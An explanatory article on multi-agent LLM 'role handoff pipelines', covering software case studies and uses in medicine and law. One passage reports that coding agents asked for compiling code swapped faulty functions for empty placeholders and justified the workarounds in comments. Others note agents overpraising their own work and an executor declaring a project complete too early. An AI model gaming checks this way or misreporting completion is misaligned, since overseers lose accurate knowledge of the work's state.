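# Role handoff pipelines in language-model agent teams: reliability, traceability, and rigidity when the task order changes

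## What is a role handoff pipeline?

A role handoff pipeline is a team of language-model agents that work in a set order. Each agent has an assigned role and passes its output to the next. In the most common version, a planner breaks the task down, an executor does the work and a reviewer checks the result. The executor is also called a solver, generator or worker, and the reviewer a critic, verifier or evaluator. Developers build these teams mostly for software, but also for healthcare, law and scientific research.

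A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model configured with a system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, and access to specific tools (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Agents SDK*). These tools might include web search or a program that executes code. This definition doesn't require each agent to have its own model, so a team of three can be one model called three times with different instructions and inputs.

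The instructions can be very short. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, print the full set for a planner, a solver and a reviewer that all run on the same 32-billion-parameter model. The planner's system prompt contains a sentence naming its role, followed by an instruction to "generate plans that contain only general instructions". The solver must "follow the provided plan to complete the task". The reviewer's prompt, the longest of the three at a couple of lines, includes instructions to look for logical errors, edge cases and inefficiencies, and to correct any problems it finds. Each task also comes with a second block of instructions, under which the planner must not calculate or answer, the solver must follow the plan strictly, and the reviewer must revise the response where it needs correcting. Apart from these instructions, the three agents differ only in their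 random seeds and the input they receive.

### A data-export request from start to finish

Suppose a manager at an online shop sends the company's agent team a one-sentence request to let customers download their order history. The planner receives the request and a description of the existing software. It writes a specification for a button on the account page that downloads a plain-text table, which any spreadsheet program can open. The table has one row per order, with the number, date, items and total, and includes only the signed-in customer's own orders. The planner adds a few tests, including one that checks that a customer with no orders gets a file with column headings and no rows.

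The executor receives the request and the specification, writes the code, and passes it on with a list of the files it changed. The reviewer receives the request, the specification and the code, runs the tests and returns a verdict. For example, if the code records dates in the server's time zone, so that some late-evening orders carry the next day's date, the reviewer fails the work and names the line at fault. In the simplest pipeline, the run ends there and a person acts on the verdict. Many designs let the reviewer send the work back to the executor for a limited number of rounds.

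The specification, the code and the verdict are artifacts, which are the documents, code, plans or records that agents pass to one another. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes work, and the duty to continue it, to another. A handoff may have a contract, which sets out the fields an artifact must contain and the conditions it must meet before the next agent may use it. For the export specification, the contract might require a file format, a list of columns, a rule about who can download what, and at least one test per requirement. An ordinary program can check that none of these fields is empty, but it can't detect that the planner left out a column for sales tax. Agents set some contracts themselves. In a coding system that the AI company Anthropic built, the generator and the evaluator agree on what "done" means for each chunk of work before the generator writes any code.

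The orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, starts each agent and gives it its input. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) lists the orchestrator's tasks: choosing the next agent, carrying state between turns, detecting stalls and deciding when the task is finished. For the export feature, a few lines of code would be enough, because the agents always run in the same order. In more open-ended designs, a manager agent makes these choices each round.

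The orchestrator can also keep a trace, a stored record of what each agent received, did and passed on. If customers complain a month later about the missing tax column, a developer can open the trace and see that the specification already lacked it. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding which agent and step caused a failure. Traces are central to *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025), which defines a traceable pipeline as one with clear roles, structured handoffs and saved records.

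Each agent sees only part of the team's work, and the missing information matters as much as what it receives. The export team's executor never sees the options that the planner rejected. The planner may have considered including cancelled orders and had a good reason to leave them out, but the specification records only the outcome. The reviewer does not see the executor's abandoned attempts, and the planner, whose turn is over, sees neither the code nor the reviewer's verdict.

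Existing systems differ in what they show each agent. The reviewer's prompt in Chun and Ahmed has slots for the task and the solver's answer but none for the plan, although the paper's general description of its sequential teams has later agents seeing all earlier responses. A reviewer without the plan could not notice that the export code departs from the specification, but it would also be less likely to inherit the specification's mistakes. Barrak gives the critic the question, the planner's answer and the executor's answer. In the sequential pipelines of Microsoft's Agent Framework, each agent can see all prior messages. The choice affects accuracy. When Chun and Ahmed masked the reasoning in their role-based team's messages, the team's scores fell.

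A team's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a directed graph *G* = (*I*, *E*), where *I* is the set of agents and a pair (*i*, *j*) in *E* is a link from agent *i* to agent *j*. The export team has three links: planner to executor, executor to reviewer, and planner to reviewer, since the reviewer also reads the specification. A return path for failed code would add a fourth. Li and colleagues let the graph change from one round to the next, whereas a pipeline normally keeps the same graph throughout.

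### Passing work and passing control

Programming toolkits also use the word "handoff" in a different sense. In OpenAI's *Handoffs* documentation, a handoff is a tool that the model can call, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". The receiving agent takes over the conversation and receives its entire history, unless the developer filters it. For example, when a customer reports a missing parcel, the triage agent calls the tool, and the refund agent answers from then on. This kind of handoff doesn't require a specification or report, and nobody has to fix the order of the agents in advance.

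OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with having a manager agent call specialists as tools. The specialists return their results, and the manager remains responsible for the reply.

*A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a content team in which a researcher passes findings to a writer, who passes a draft to an editor. If the sequence is fixed, the writer cannot ask the researcher for another source. In the version with transferable control, the developer decides which links exist and adds one from the writer back to the researcher. The writer then decides during the run whether to use it.

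A role handoff pipeline passes artifacts between roles in an order its designer chose beforehand. Passing artifacts can be combined with transferring control, since a transfer of control can also carry structured data. In OpenAI's example, an escalation agent receives a stated reason for the escalation along with the conversation.

### Step order and turn order

Any pipeline has a step order, which is the order of the parts of the task, and a turn order, which is the order in which the agents act. In the export example, the steps are to specify the export, write the code, and test it, and the agents act in the order planner, executor, reviewer. The two orders are easy to confuse here because they match.

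The order of the steps and the order of the turns can differ. If the executor stalled and the orchestrator gave the coding to the reviewer, the steps would stay in order, but the turns would run planner, reviewer, reviewer. If the executor wrote automated tests before the code instead of after it, two steps would swap places, but the order of the turns would stay the same.

Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, a guide for software architects, defines sequential orchestration as a pattern in which the workflow, rather than the agents, determines which agent goes next. This definition doesn't specify what an agent does with its turn, so a team can keep a rigid turn order and still let its agents choose their own roles or revise the plan. An experiment in which a fixed order helped or hurt is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which order the experimenters fixed.

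Dependencies between parts of the work limit how far the steps can move. The export code depends on the list of columns, but the button's label doesn't depend on the file format. A dependency graph shows which parts require the results of which others. Replanning means changing the remaining steps, their order or their owners after work has begun.

### ChatDev and MetaGPT

The role handoff pipeline came out of software engineering in 2023 and was modeled on the waterfall process, which predates language models. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025) describes waterfall as a sequence of activities, such as requirements, design, implementation and testing, in which each activity depends on the deliverables of the one before. Two systems assigned these activities to agents.

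*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual software company with roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. Development has design, coding and testing phases, which together contain five subtasks. Each subtask is a chat in which one agent gives instructions and another proposes solutions. The chat ends after two modifications that leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. Only the agreed solution moves on, so an agent entering a new phase receives the solutions from all earlier phases but none of the conversation that led to them. This kept the input within what the models of the day could handle, and Qian and colleagues also expected it to keep the agents focused on the subtask.

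When the researchers removed the role descriptions from the prompts, the share of generated programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. The dialogues partly explain what the descriptions did. A role included preferences and habits as well as a job title. For example, the programmer built graphical interfaces when its role included a preference for them, and wrote command-line programs when that line was removed.

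In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) replaced free conversation between agents with required documents. They compared such conversation to the game of telephone, in which a message degrades as it passes from person to person. They modeled the workflow on standard operating procedures, a company's written rules for who produces what and in which form. A product manager writes a requirements document. An architect turns it into lists of files, data structures and interface definitions, and a project manager distributes the tasks. An engineer writes the code and runs it, with up to three retries if it fails, and a quality-assurance engineer writes further tests.

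These documents go into a shared message pool. Each agent subscribes to the ones that concern its role and starts work only when everything it depends on has arrived. MetaGPT's agents therefore work one after another, but an agent can read documents from roles other than the one just before it. For example, the engineer can read the product manager's requirements directly, even though two other roles act in between.

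In a test on two tasks, an engineer agent working alone produced code that scored 1.0 on a four-point scale of whether it ran, while a team that added a product manager, an architect and a project manager scored 4.0. The cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39, and the number of manual corrections fell from 10 to 2.5. Two tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the comparisons between MetaGPT and ChatDev are no more conclusive. Hong and colleagues scored MetaGPT at 3.75 for executability and ChatDev at 2.25, using seven tasks from their own collection. Qian and colleagues used their own set of software descriptions and found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. Each group's system did better on that group's tasks and measures. Because the systems differ in much besides their handoffs, neither result shows whether passing documents between roles works better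 than chat.

### What designers expected, and what it might cost

The case for regular handoffs began as an analogy with human organisations. A narrow role needs shorter instructions and fewer tools. When a handoff uses a required form, missing information leaves an empty field that a program can detect. The form also leaves less room for idle chatter, which Hong and colleagues illustrate with a joking example of a product manager and an architect chatting about lunch. Qian and colleagues expected the chain to make development transparent, because a person can inspect each intermediate solution and look for where things went wrong. Microsoft's guide adds that developers can test and debug agents one at a time and give each a different model.

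However, a pipeline can pass on mistakes as efficiently as it passes on work. A later agent may repair an earlier error, leave it in place, or spoil a result that was correct. In the export example, no check would catch the missing tax column, because the planner wrote both the list of columns and the tests. Barrak's traceable pipeline addresses this kind of silent failure, in which the run continues with no immediate sign of trouble. Anthropic restricted its planner to high-level design because an error in a detailed specification would cascade into the code.

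A pipeline can also take longer and use more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than a single agent. ChatDev took 148 seconds and about 22,900 tokens per program, compared with 16 seconds and 7,200 tokens for a single-agent system. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent where they can, because splitting the work too early adds more prompts, traces and approvals without necessarily improving the result.

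The last drawback is rigidity. Microsoft's guide advises against sequential orchestration when the work requires backtracking or the right next step depends on an intermediate result. For example, the executor might discover, halfway through writing the export code, that orders from before 2020 are in a second database with no item lists. The specification is now wrong, but the planner has already finished and the fixed sequence gives the executor no way to ask for a correction, so it can only guess or fail.

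## How do software teams of agents divide and pass on work?

In 2026 several companies described software projects that teams of agents had worked on for hours, days or weeks. Their engineers kept changing the pipelines, so the accounts record which roles they added and dropped.

The main example in this section is a system built by Anthropic engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran, who described it in March 2026. Its three agents, a planner, a generator and an evaluator, turn a short request into a working web application. All three run on Anthropic's model Claude inside a harness, the software that controls what a model reads, which tools it has and when it runs.

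In an earlier Anthropic harness, one agent split a specification into features and another built them one at a time, but two problems remained. First, the model lost coherence on long jobs as its context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up. Some models also rushed to finish when they seemed to be nearing the limit, which Anthropic's engineers call "context anxiety". Second, agents praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make the generator critical of itself.

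### A specification without technical detail

The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Its instructions are to set an ambitious scope but keep the design high-level, so that early mistakes don't spread into the code. The generator then works out how to build the product.

In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, Rajasekaran's colleagues Prabaker and Wilson (2026) recall that Anthropic's earlier harness could list hundreds of features at the start, which forced later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. In the newer system, the planner still doesn't revise its work. The harness regularly gives the generator and the evaluator the original specification again, and those two agents settle everything the specification leaves open.

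It leaves a lot open. Nobody can test a line such as "users can edit levels" until someone decides what editing includes.

### Agreeing on "done"

The generator works in sprints, each covering a small part of the product. Before each sprint, it proposes what it will build and which tests would show success. The evaluator objects to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases, and the two revise the proposal until they agree on a sprint contract. To communicate, one agent writes a file and the other replies in the same file or a new one. In a project to build a video-game maker, the contract for the level editor had 27 criteria, including that dragging the rectangle tool must fill an area with the selected tile.

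Agents don't always agree. *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (2026) tried a similar contract review on five small tasks. Three plans passed in the first round. A fourth, for a technical blog post, passed in the second, after the reviewer noticed that it had no step for making charts. The agents never agreed on the fifth, a dashboard, and after three rounds the system went ahead with the generator's revised plan. A cap on rounds stops the pipeline from stalling, but it lets work begin under a contract the reviewer has not accepted.

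The planner can also write the contract, as it does in *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026). There, a similar team refines mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The orchestrator gives the generator and the evaluator the location of the contract file and little else. If sprints keep failing, the orchestrator treats the planner as stuck and in need of human help.

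### Testing the running program

At the end of a sprint, Rajasekaran's generator checks its own work and passes it to the evaluator. The evaluator uses Playwright, a browser automation tool, to click through the application as a user would. It also tests the server and the database, then scores the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a detailed account of what went wrong.

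Some of the faults in the game maker were narrow. The rectangle tool placed tiles only at the two ends of the drag. A request to reorder animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, had not caught the reordering fault.

The evaluator needed a lot of tuning before it worked this well. In early runs it would find a real problem, dismiss it as minor, and approve the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtle bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that a careful person would not have given, and rewrote the prompt to address them. The grading seemed reasonable after several rounds of this, but the evaluator still missed small layout faults and some bugs in deeply nested features. Its standard is therefore largely one developer's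 judgment, added to the prompt case by case.

Prabaker and Wilson report that they tried giving the evaluator the generator's traces but preferred a structured handoff without them, because an evaluator that reads the generator's reasoning can pick up its mistaken confidence.

### The game maker and the audio workstation

Rajasekaran compared the full team with a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. Each received a one-sentence request for a retro game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor and a playable test mode. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the team took six hours and cost $200. The team's planner had expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints, including music, animation and an AI level designer that were not in the request.

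The single agent's game didn't work because the characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the keyboard. In the team's version, Rajasekaran could move a character and play, although the character overlapped with a platform after a jump and a wall was too high to get past.

These were single runs judged by the system's author. They can't show which part of the system helped, because the team had a longer specification, a separate tester and far more computing time. Rajasekaran reports no run in which a single agent had the planner's specification or $200 to spend.

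A later run used a simplified harness and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The request was for a digital audio workstation, a program for composing and mixing music, that would run in a browser. The job took just under four hours and cost about $124:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| Building, round 1 | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| Evaluation, round 1 | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
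| Building, round 2 | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Evaluation, round 2 | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Building, round 3 | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Evaluation, round 3 | 9.6 min | $4.06 |

The planner and the evaluator together cost less than $11. The second and third rounds of building, which acted on the evaluator's feedback, cost almost $43, about a third of the total.

The evaluator found substantial gaps. After the first round, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. After the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The finished program could produce a short song from prompts, but Prabaker and Wilson judged the music poor. The evaluator could not have noticed this because Claude can't hear.

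This was again a single run judged by its author. The lower bill doesn't prove that the simpler harness is cheaper, because the task and model also changed.

### What Anthropic removed

Rajasekaran treats every component of a harness as an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and these assumptions go out of date as models improve. The first component dropped was the context reset, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a fresh agent from a handoff file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed resets because of its context anxiety. Opus 4.5 largely didn't, so the game-maker agents worked in one continuous session while the software summarized older material to save space. Prabaker dates the end of resets one model later, to Opus 4.6.

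Rajasekaran then tried to cut the harness back radically. The smaller version performed worse, and it was hard to tell which missing component was responsible, so Rajasekaran switched to removing one component at a time. The sprints were the next to be removed, because Opus 4.6 could build coherently for over two hours without having the work divided up. The evaluator, which had graded sprints, now tested the application after the full build and sent it back for repairs.

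The planner stayed because the generator, given only the raw request, started coding without a specification and built an application with fewer features. The evaluator was now worth the overhead only on work at the edge of what the generator could do alone. The agents also kept their shared files.

The simplification therefore kept the turn order, in which the planner acts first and the generator and evaluator then alternate. It made the step order much freer, since the generator now decides how to arrange the work within a build. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) also takes a less structured approach, with a planner that starts with a single worker and adds structure only when a test shows that it helps.

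### Roles that Cursor tried and dropped

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, tried more arrangements and used far more agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published in January 2026, describes hundreds of agents that spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch. Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the designs that preceded the final one.

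At first the agents had no roles. They claimed tasks in a shared file, which each agent locked while using it. Agents forgot to release the lock, and twenty agents slowed until they got only as much done as one to three would. They also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, since no agent was responsible for the whole project.

Cursor then introduced something close to a role handoff pipeline. A planner set out the approach and the deliverables, an executor took charge of the plan and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether the team needed another round. This resolved many of the coordination problems, but no round could end until its slowest worker finished. Because all the planning came first, agents that went wrong could not correct course until the next round. Lin concluded that the system was "too rigid".

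The next version had no separate planner, and Cursor later removed the judge as well. The executor could now change the plan at any time, but it also had to do research, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the job was finished. It started doing the workers' tasks itself, stopped at random and declared the project complete too early. Lin attributes these failures to the executor having too many roles at once.

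The final design brought planners back and kept them involved as the work progressed. A planner owns part of the goal, writes no code, and can create subplanners for narrower parts. A worker completes one task on its own copy of the code and returns a handoff describing what it did, any concerns or findings, and any departures from the task. The planner can then change the remaining tasks. The executor in the data-export example needed a similar way to report back and get the plan changed when it discovered the second database.

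Cursor also dropped an integrator that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were waiting on one agent. Strict quality checks caused similar delays. When every commit (a saved set of changes) had to be free of errors, one typo could halt the system while many agents tried to fix it. Cursor chose to tolerate a small, steady error rate, and Lin suggests a final repair pass before release. Anthropic's thresholds suit a team with one generator, where a failed sprint delays no other agents.

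In July 2026 Cursor tested an improved version on a different project. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how the old and new systems rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual. Both had the same models and time limit, and neither had access to the test suite Cursor used for grading. After four hours the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%. Every configuration of the new system eventually passed all the tests.

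The old system already had planners and workers, so dividing the roles can't explain the improvement. The new system made planners settle design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents. It also had several reviewers that each saw different material, and a neutral agent that handled conflicts between agents' edits. That agent did part of the integrator's old job, but work without conflicts didn't have to wait for it. With Grok 4.5, one of the models used, the old system produced more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor paused it in its second hour, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Cursor changed many things at once, including the software that stores the code, so the experiment doesn't show how much any one change contributed.

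Dividing the roles made it possible to use cheaper models. The SQLite project cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker. It cost $1,339, with similar quality, when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work. The planner accounted for about two-thirds of the $1,339, although it produced a small fraction of the tokens.

### What agents pass on

A team does not need a planner agent if it already has a plan that every agent can read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes converting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. Sumner, who works for Bun's owner, Anthropic, spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate recurring patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. They tried the guide on three files before starting on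 the remaining 1,445.

For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. With about 64 agents running at a time, the job took 11 days and cost around $165,000. The new version passed the existing test suite on every platform, but it introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and now failed), which the team has since fixed.

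Sumner had to correct the reviewers here too. When he asked for code that would compile, agents replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behavior stopped within a few hours. Bun was also an unusually favorable case for agents, because the old program already defined the correct behavior and its tests made more than a million checks. A team that starts from a one-sentence request has to define the correct behavior and write the tests itself.

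*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product of about a million lines that agents wrote over five months, starting from an empty repository and with no fixed planner role. For complex work, the agents keep an execution plan in the repository with a log of progress and decisions, so a later agent can see why an earlier one changed course. Other agents review each change until they are satisfied, but few automatic checks can block it. Lopopolo reasons, much as Cursor does, that when agents work this fast, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a slower project.

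*Agent Team Work Zone* (Wang, 2026) stores the working notes of teams in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which otherwise loses a team's members when a session ends. Its handoff command collects the progress so far, the files involved, the decisions made and the open questions. It also records why the task exists, which Wang considers the easiest thing to lose in a transfer. The suggested next steps are labelled non-binding, so the receiving agent can choose its own method. For the export feature, the executor could have learned from such a handoff why the planner left out cancelled orders, and could have judged whether the reason also applied to the older database.

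Wang's system also keeps a record of who handed over what. The sender marks a task as handed off instead of deleting it, and only the agent that issued a message may archive it. An earlier rule let recipients archive messages, but when a message had several recipients, each left the archiving to the others. Sometimes a recipient archived a message before the sender had seen the result. Wang found these problems while using the system to build itself. Wang reports no benchmarks or user studies, so it remains untested whether agents do a task better when they know the reason for it.

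## How do pipelines in healthcare, law and science differ?

A software team can run its program every few minutes to see whether it works, but agents in healthcare, law and science usually rely on slower or weaker checks. A clinic may not learn the correct diagnosis until weeks after the visit, a cited statute may exist but not support the claim, and a new measurement in physics has no published value to match. Designers in these fields have therefore put much of their effort into deciding who checks the work and at which steps a person approves it.

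### Taking a patient's history

*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that 45% of clinical multi-agent studies use sequential handoffs, compared with 36% that use a supervisor to delegate the work and combine the results.

The question-answering pipeline in *MARC v1* (2026) runs three agents in sequence. An extractor passes context to a reasoner, the reasoner ends with a verdict line in a standard format, and a third agent returns that line word for word. The same framework's radiology pipeline branches, sending healthy reports straight to a final evaluator and abnormal ones first through agents that classify them and handle follow-up.

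*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer pipeline that ends with a physician. The system, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that must not give patients individual medical advice. Its dialogue agent interviews the patient by text in three phases. First it takes a history, then it draws up a differential diagnosis (a list of possible conditions) and asks questions to tell them apart, and finally it summarizes what it learned so that the patient can correct it. A guardrail agent checks each reply for medical advice before the patient sees it and rewrites it if necessary, with at most three attempts per turn.

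When the conversation ends, another agent turns the transcript into a SOAP note, a standard medical record with subjective, objective, assessment and plan sections. It first summarizes the patient's account and the measurable findings, then infers the diagnosis and plan from them, and finally drafts a message to the patient. The software only lets the agent produce text that fits the required structure, so the next step in the pipeline can rely on the note's format.

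A physician then sees the transcript, the note and the message side by side, and can edit the note and the message but not the transcript. They either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The design has no route back to the dialogue agent, so the physician has to take over if that agent left out a question.

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios, with actors as patients. Twenty early-career physicians and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same ban on advice. More experienced physicians reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the results. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms that the examiners considered important, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared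 with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably understates what clinicians can do, because they don't normally work this way. It also had no arm in which a single model did the whole job, so it can't show whether separate dialogue, guardrail and note agents helped.

The physicians' edits did not improve diagnostic quality in 93.3% of g-AMIE's scenarios, and they lowered it in 21.7%. The review is still necessary in many places because the law requires a licensed professional to take responsibility for a diagnosis. But based on this experiment, designers have little reason to rely on the review to correct errors.

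AMIE also interviewed 100 real patients before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). A physician watched each chat live and could stop it for reasons such as a risk of harm or severe distress, but never needed to. The physician corrected any errors with the patient afterward. The treating clinician then received the transcript and a summary.

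Eight weeks later, researchers checked each patient's chart and found that AMIE's list had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Independent raters judged the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. The study had no control group and excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. It tested a handoff from an AI system to a clinician but not between agents, because this version of AMIE is one agent that works through five phases.

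### Comparisons with a single model

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, compared a team with a single model. Their system checks for seven warning signs that a headache has a dangerous cause, such as a sudden "thunderclap" onset or a stiff neck. An orchestrator reads the case and chooses which of seven specialist agents to call. It produces a short structured record containing the agents' names, a reason of at most 30 words, and quotations from the case. The chosen specialists work in parallel, and each returns a yes or no with its evidence.

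Small models sometimes failed to call a specialist that the case required. Wu and colleagues therefore added an ordinary program that calls any missing specialists before the system combines the answers.

The study tested five open models on 90 published cases that two headache specialists had labeled. Each model worked alone and as a team of agents, with either a short question about each warning sign or detailed criteria from clinical guidelines. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a system misses warning signs or reports false ones.

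| Model | Alone, short questions | Alone, guidelines | Team, short questions | Team, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-30b | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.568 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.603 |
| Qwen-8b | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 |

Splitting the work lowered the scores of four of the five models with short questions, but the team beat the single model every time with the guidelines. Wu and colleagues write that the team with the guidelines scored highest for every model, but Llama did slightly better alone with short questions.

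The guidelines lowered the scores of models working alone, perhaps because one model had to apply seven sets of criteria at once. The roles seem to have helped mainly by giving each agent a job small enough for it to use detailed instructions. Wu and colleagues consider even the best score, 0.605, too low for clinical use.

A team can also be more accurate than a single agent when the workload is heavy. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave agents batches of routine tasks, such as finding research abstracts, extracting fields from discharge notes and calculating doses. Either a single agent received the whole batch, or an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker. As the batches grew from 5 tasks to 80, the team's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 65.3%, while the single agent's fell from 73.1% to 16.6%.

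The single agent had to keep all the tasks in one growing context. With GPT-4.1-mini, it used 3.9 million tokens on a batch of 80 tasks, while the team used 60,000. But the workers never built on one another's results, so the experiment shows the benefit of keeping unrelated tasks apart and provides little evidence about handoffs between roles.

### Late test results and difficult cases

g-AMIE's agents finish before anyone carries out the tests that their plan may recommend, so only the physician can act on a late result. Other designs keep the diagnosis open. In the simulated medical team of *Ask WhAI* (2025), a laboratory agent holds hidden results and adds the ones that doctors ordered to the medical record at the end of each encounter. In *MedAction* (2026), each new prompt lists every test so far, the tests that are unavailable and the latest results. If a key test is unavailable, the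 instructions tell the model to consider other diagnoses that available tests could confirm.

However, a model that receives new evidence may not use it. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) examines language models on 181 cases, with six successive diagnoses in each. When a diagnosis was wrong and the model then received a new fact, its next diagnosis was still wrong 272 of 330 times.

Some models also submit a diagnosis too early. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) took cases in which a model had done this and showed it the evidence up to the deciding result. The share of cases in which it ranked the correct diagnosis first was 19.7 to 33.3 percentage points above its original accuracy, depending on the model. Both experiments tested models outside a handoff pipeline, but they suggest that sending a late result to the right agent solves only part of the problem.

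A detailed trace can at least let a clinician see whether a late result had any effect on an agent's diagnosis. The agent in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) gives a probability for each disease after every action. The study examined these probabilities for 546 admissions. For 10 of 12 diseases, the probability of the true disease rose most, on average, after a test that the guideline uses to diagnose it.

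*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranges agents in up to three tiers, modeled on nurses, physicians and specialists, so that cases can go to a more senior agent when needed. Each agent returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and a binary flag for whether it recommends escalation. The case becomes a candidate for the next tier if any agent raises its flag or if the tier as a whole agrees to escalate. The upper tier can accept the case or return it with feedback. A final agent reads all the opinions and writes the assessment.

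The system chooses its agents at the start and can't add any later. If a case first looks like a stomach complaint but turns out to involve the heart, the case can move up a tier, but the system can't add a cardiologist if it didn't recruit one at the start. The outpatient system in *Beyond the Individual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more flexible here because its orchestrator activates specialists during the consultation. It also keeps evidence collection separate from diagnosis.

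Kim and colleagues compared their tiers with single agents and other teams on five safety benchmarks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tiers scored 62.0 on medical triage, while the best alternatives scored 57.1 and a single model with a plain prompt scored 53.2. On another benchmark, the tiers led by 0.7 points, less than the reported margin of error. In another study with clinicians, expert feedback raised triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

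The agents often flagged cases for human review when their confidence was above 0.90, mostly cases they rated as high or critical risk. A rule that triggered review only at low confidence would have missed those cases.

### Checking legal citations

In law, agents can check their work against outside sources as they go by looking up the citations. *L-MARS* (Yuan and Wang, 2025) describes a legal question-answering system that searches for sources and has a judge check the evidence over several turns. A further step, called Faith-Search, looks up the citations in the finished draft again and repairs any that don't lead to a source.

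Yuan and Wang audited the answers to 100 bar exam questions claim by claim. Compared with a basic system that retrieves documents and then answers, the judge loop raised the citation F1 score from 0.13 to 0.25 and cut the share of answers without citations from 34% to 13%. Answer accuracy barely changed, so grading only the answers would have missed most of the improvement.

Faith-Search reduced unreachable citations to below 1% but did not improve the F1 score. Checking that a source exists is easy, but an agent has to read and interpret the source to tell whether it supports the claim.

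In a second test with 50 questions, pipelines that retrieved sources before drafting scored about 0.75 for citations, while a single agent with web search scored 0.22. The pipelines scored only 0.25 on the other set of questions, so the result depends heavily on the questions.

A citation check can't find a relevant clause that the search missed. Contracts often define a term in one section and refer back to it much later with phrases like "such rate". *AgentTune* (2026) measures how often a search finds all the passages needed to answer a question about such terms. A single search that returned eight passages made the answer available for 68.3% of questions, compared with 93.3% for perfect retrieval. For nearly a third of the questions, the drafting agent therefore didn't have the passages it needed. A reviewer that only compares the draft with the retrieved passages would not notice, because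 the two could still match.

Legal drafting can follow a similar loop. In *From Query to Counsel* (2026), a draft agent answers a client's question, and a manager agent checks whether the answer is clear, concise and legally complete, including its references to statutes. If it isn't, the manager activates other agents to improve it, so the steps after the first draft depend on what the manager finds wrong.

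Copying a law firm's procedure goes back at least to Chatlaw, a legal assistant from 2024. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) also describes teams of agents that draft business documents, validate them and check them for compliance.

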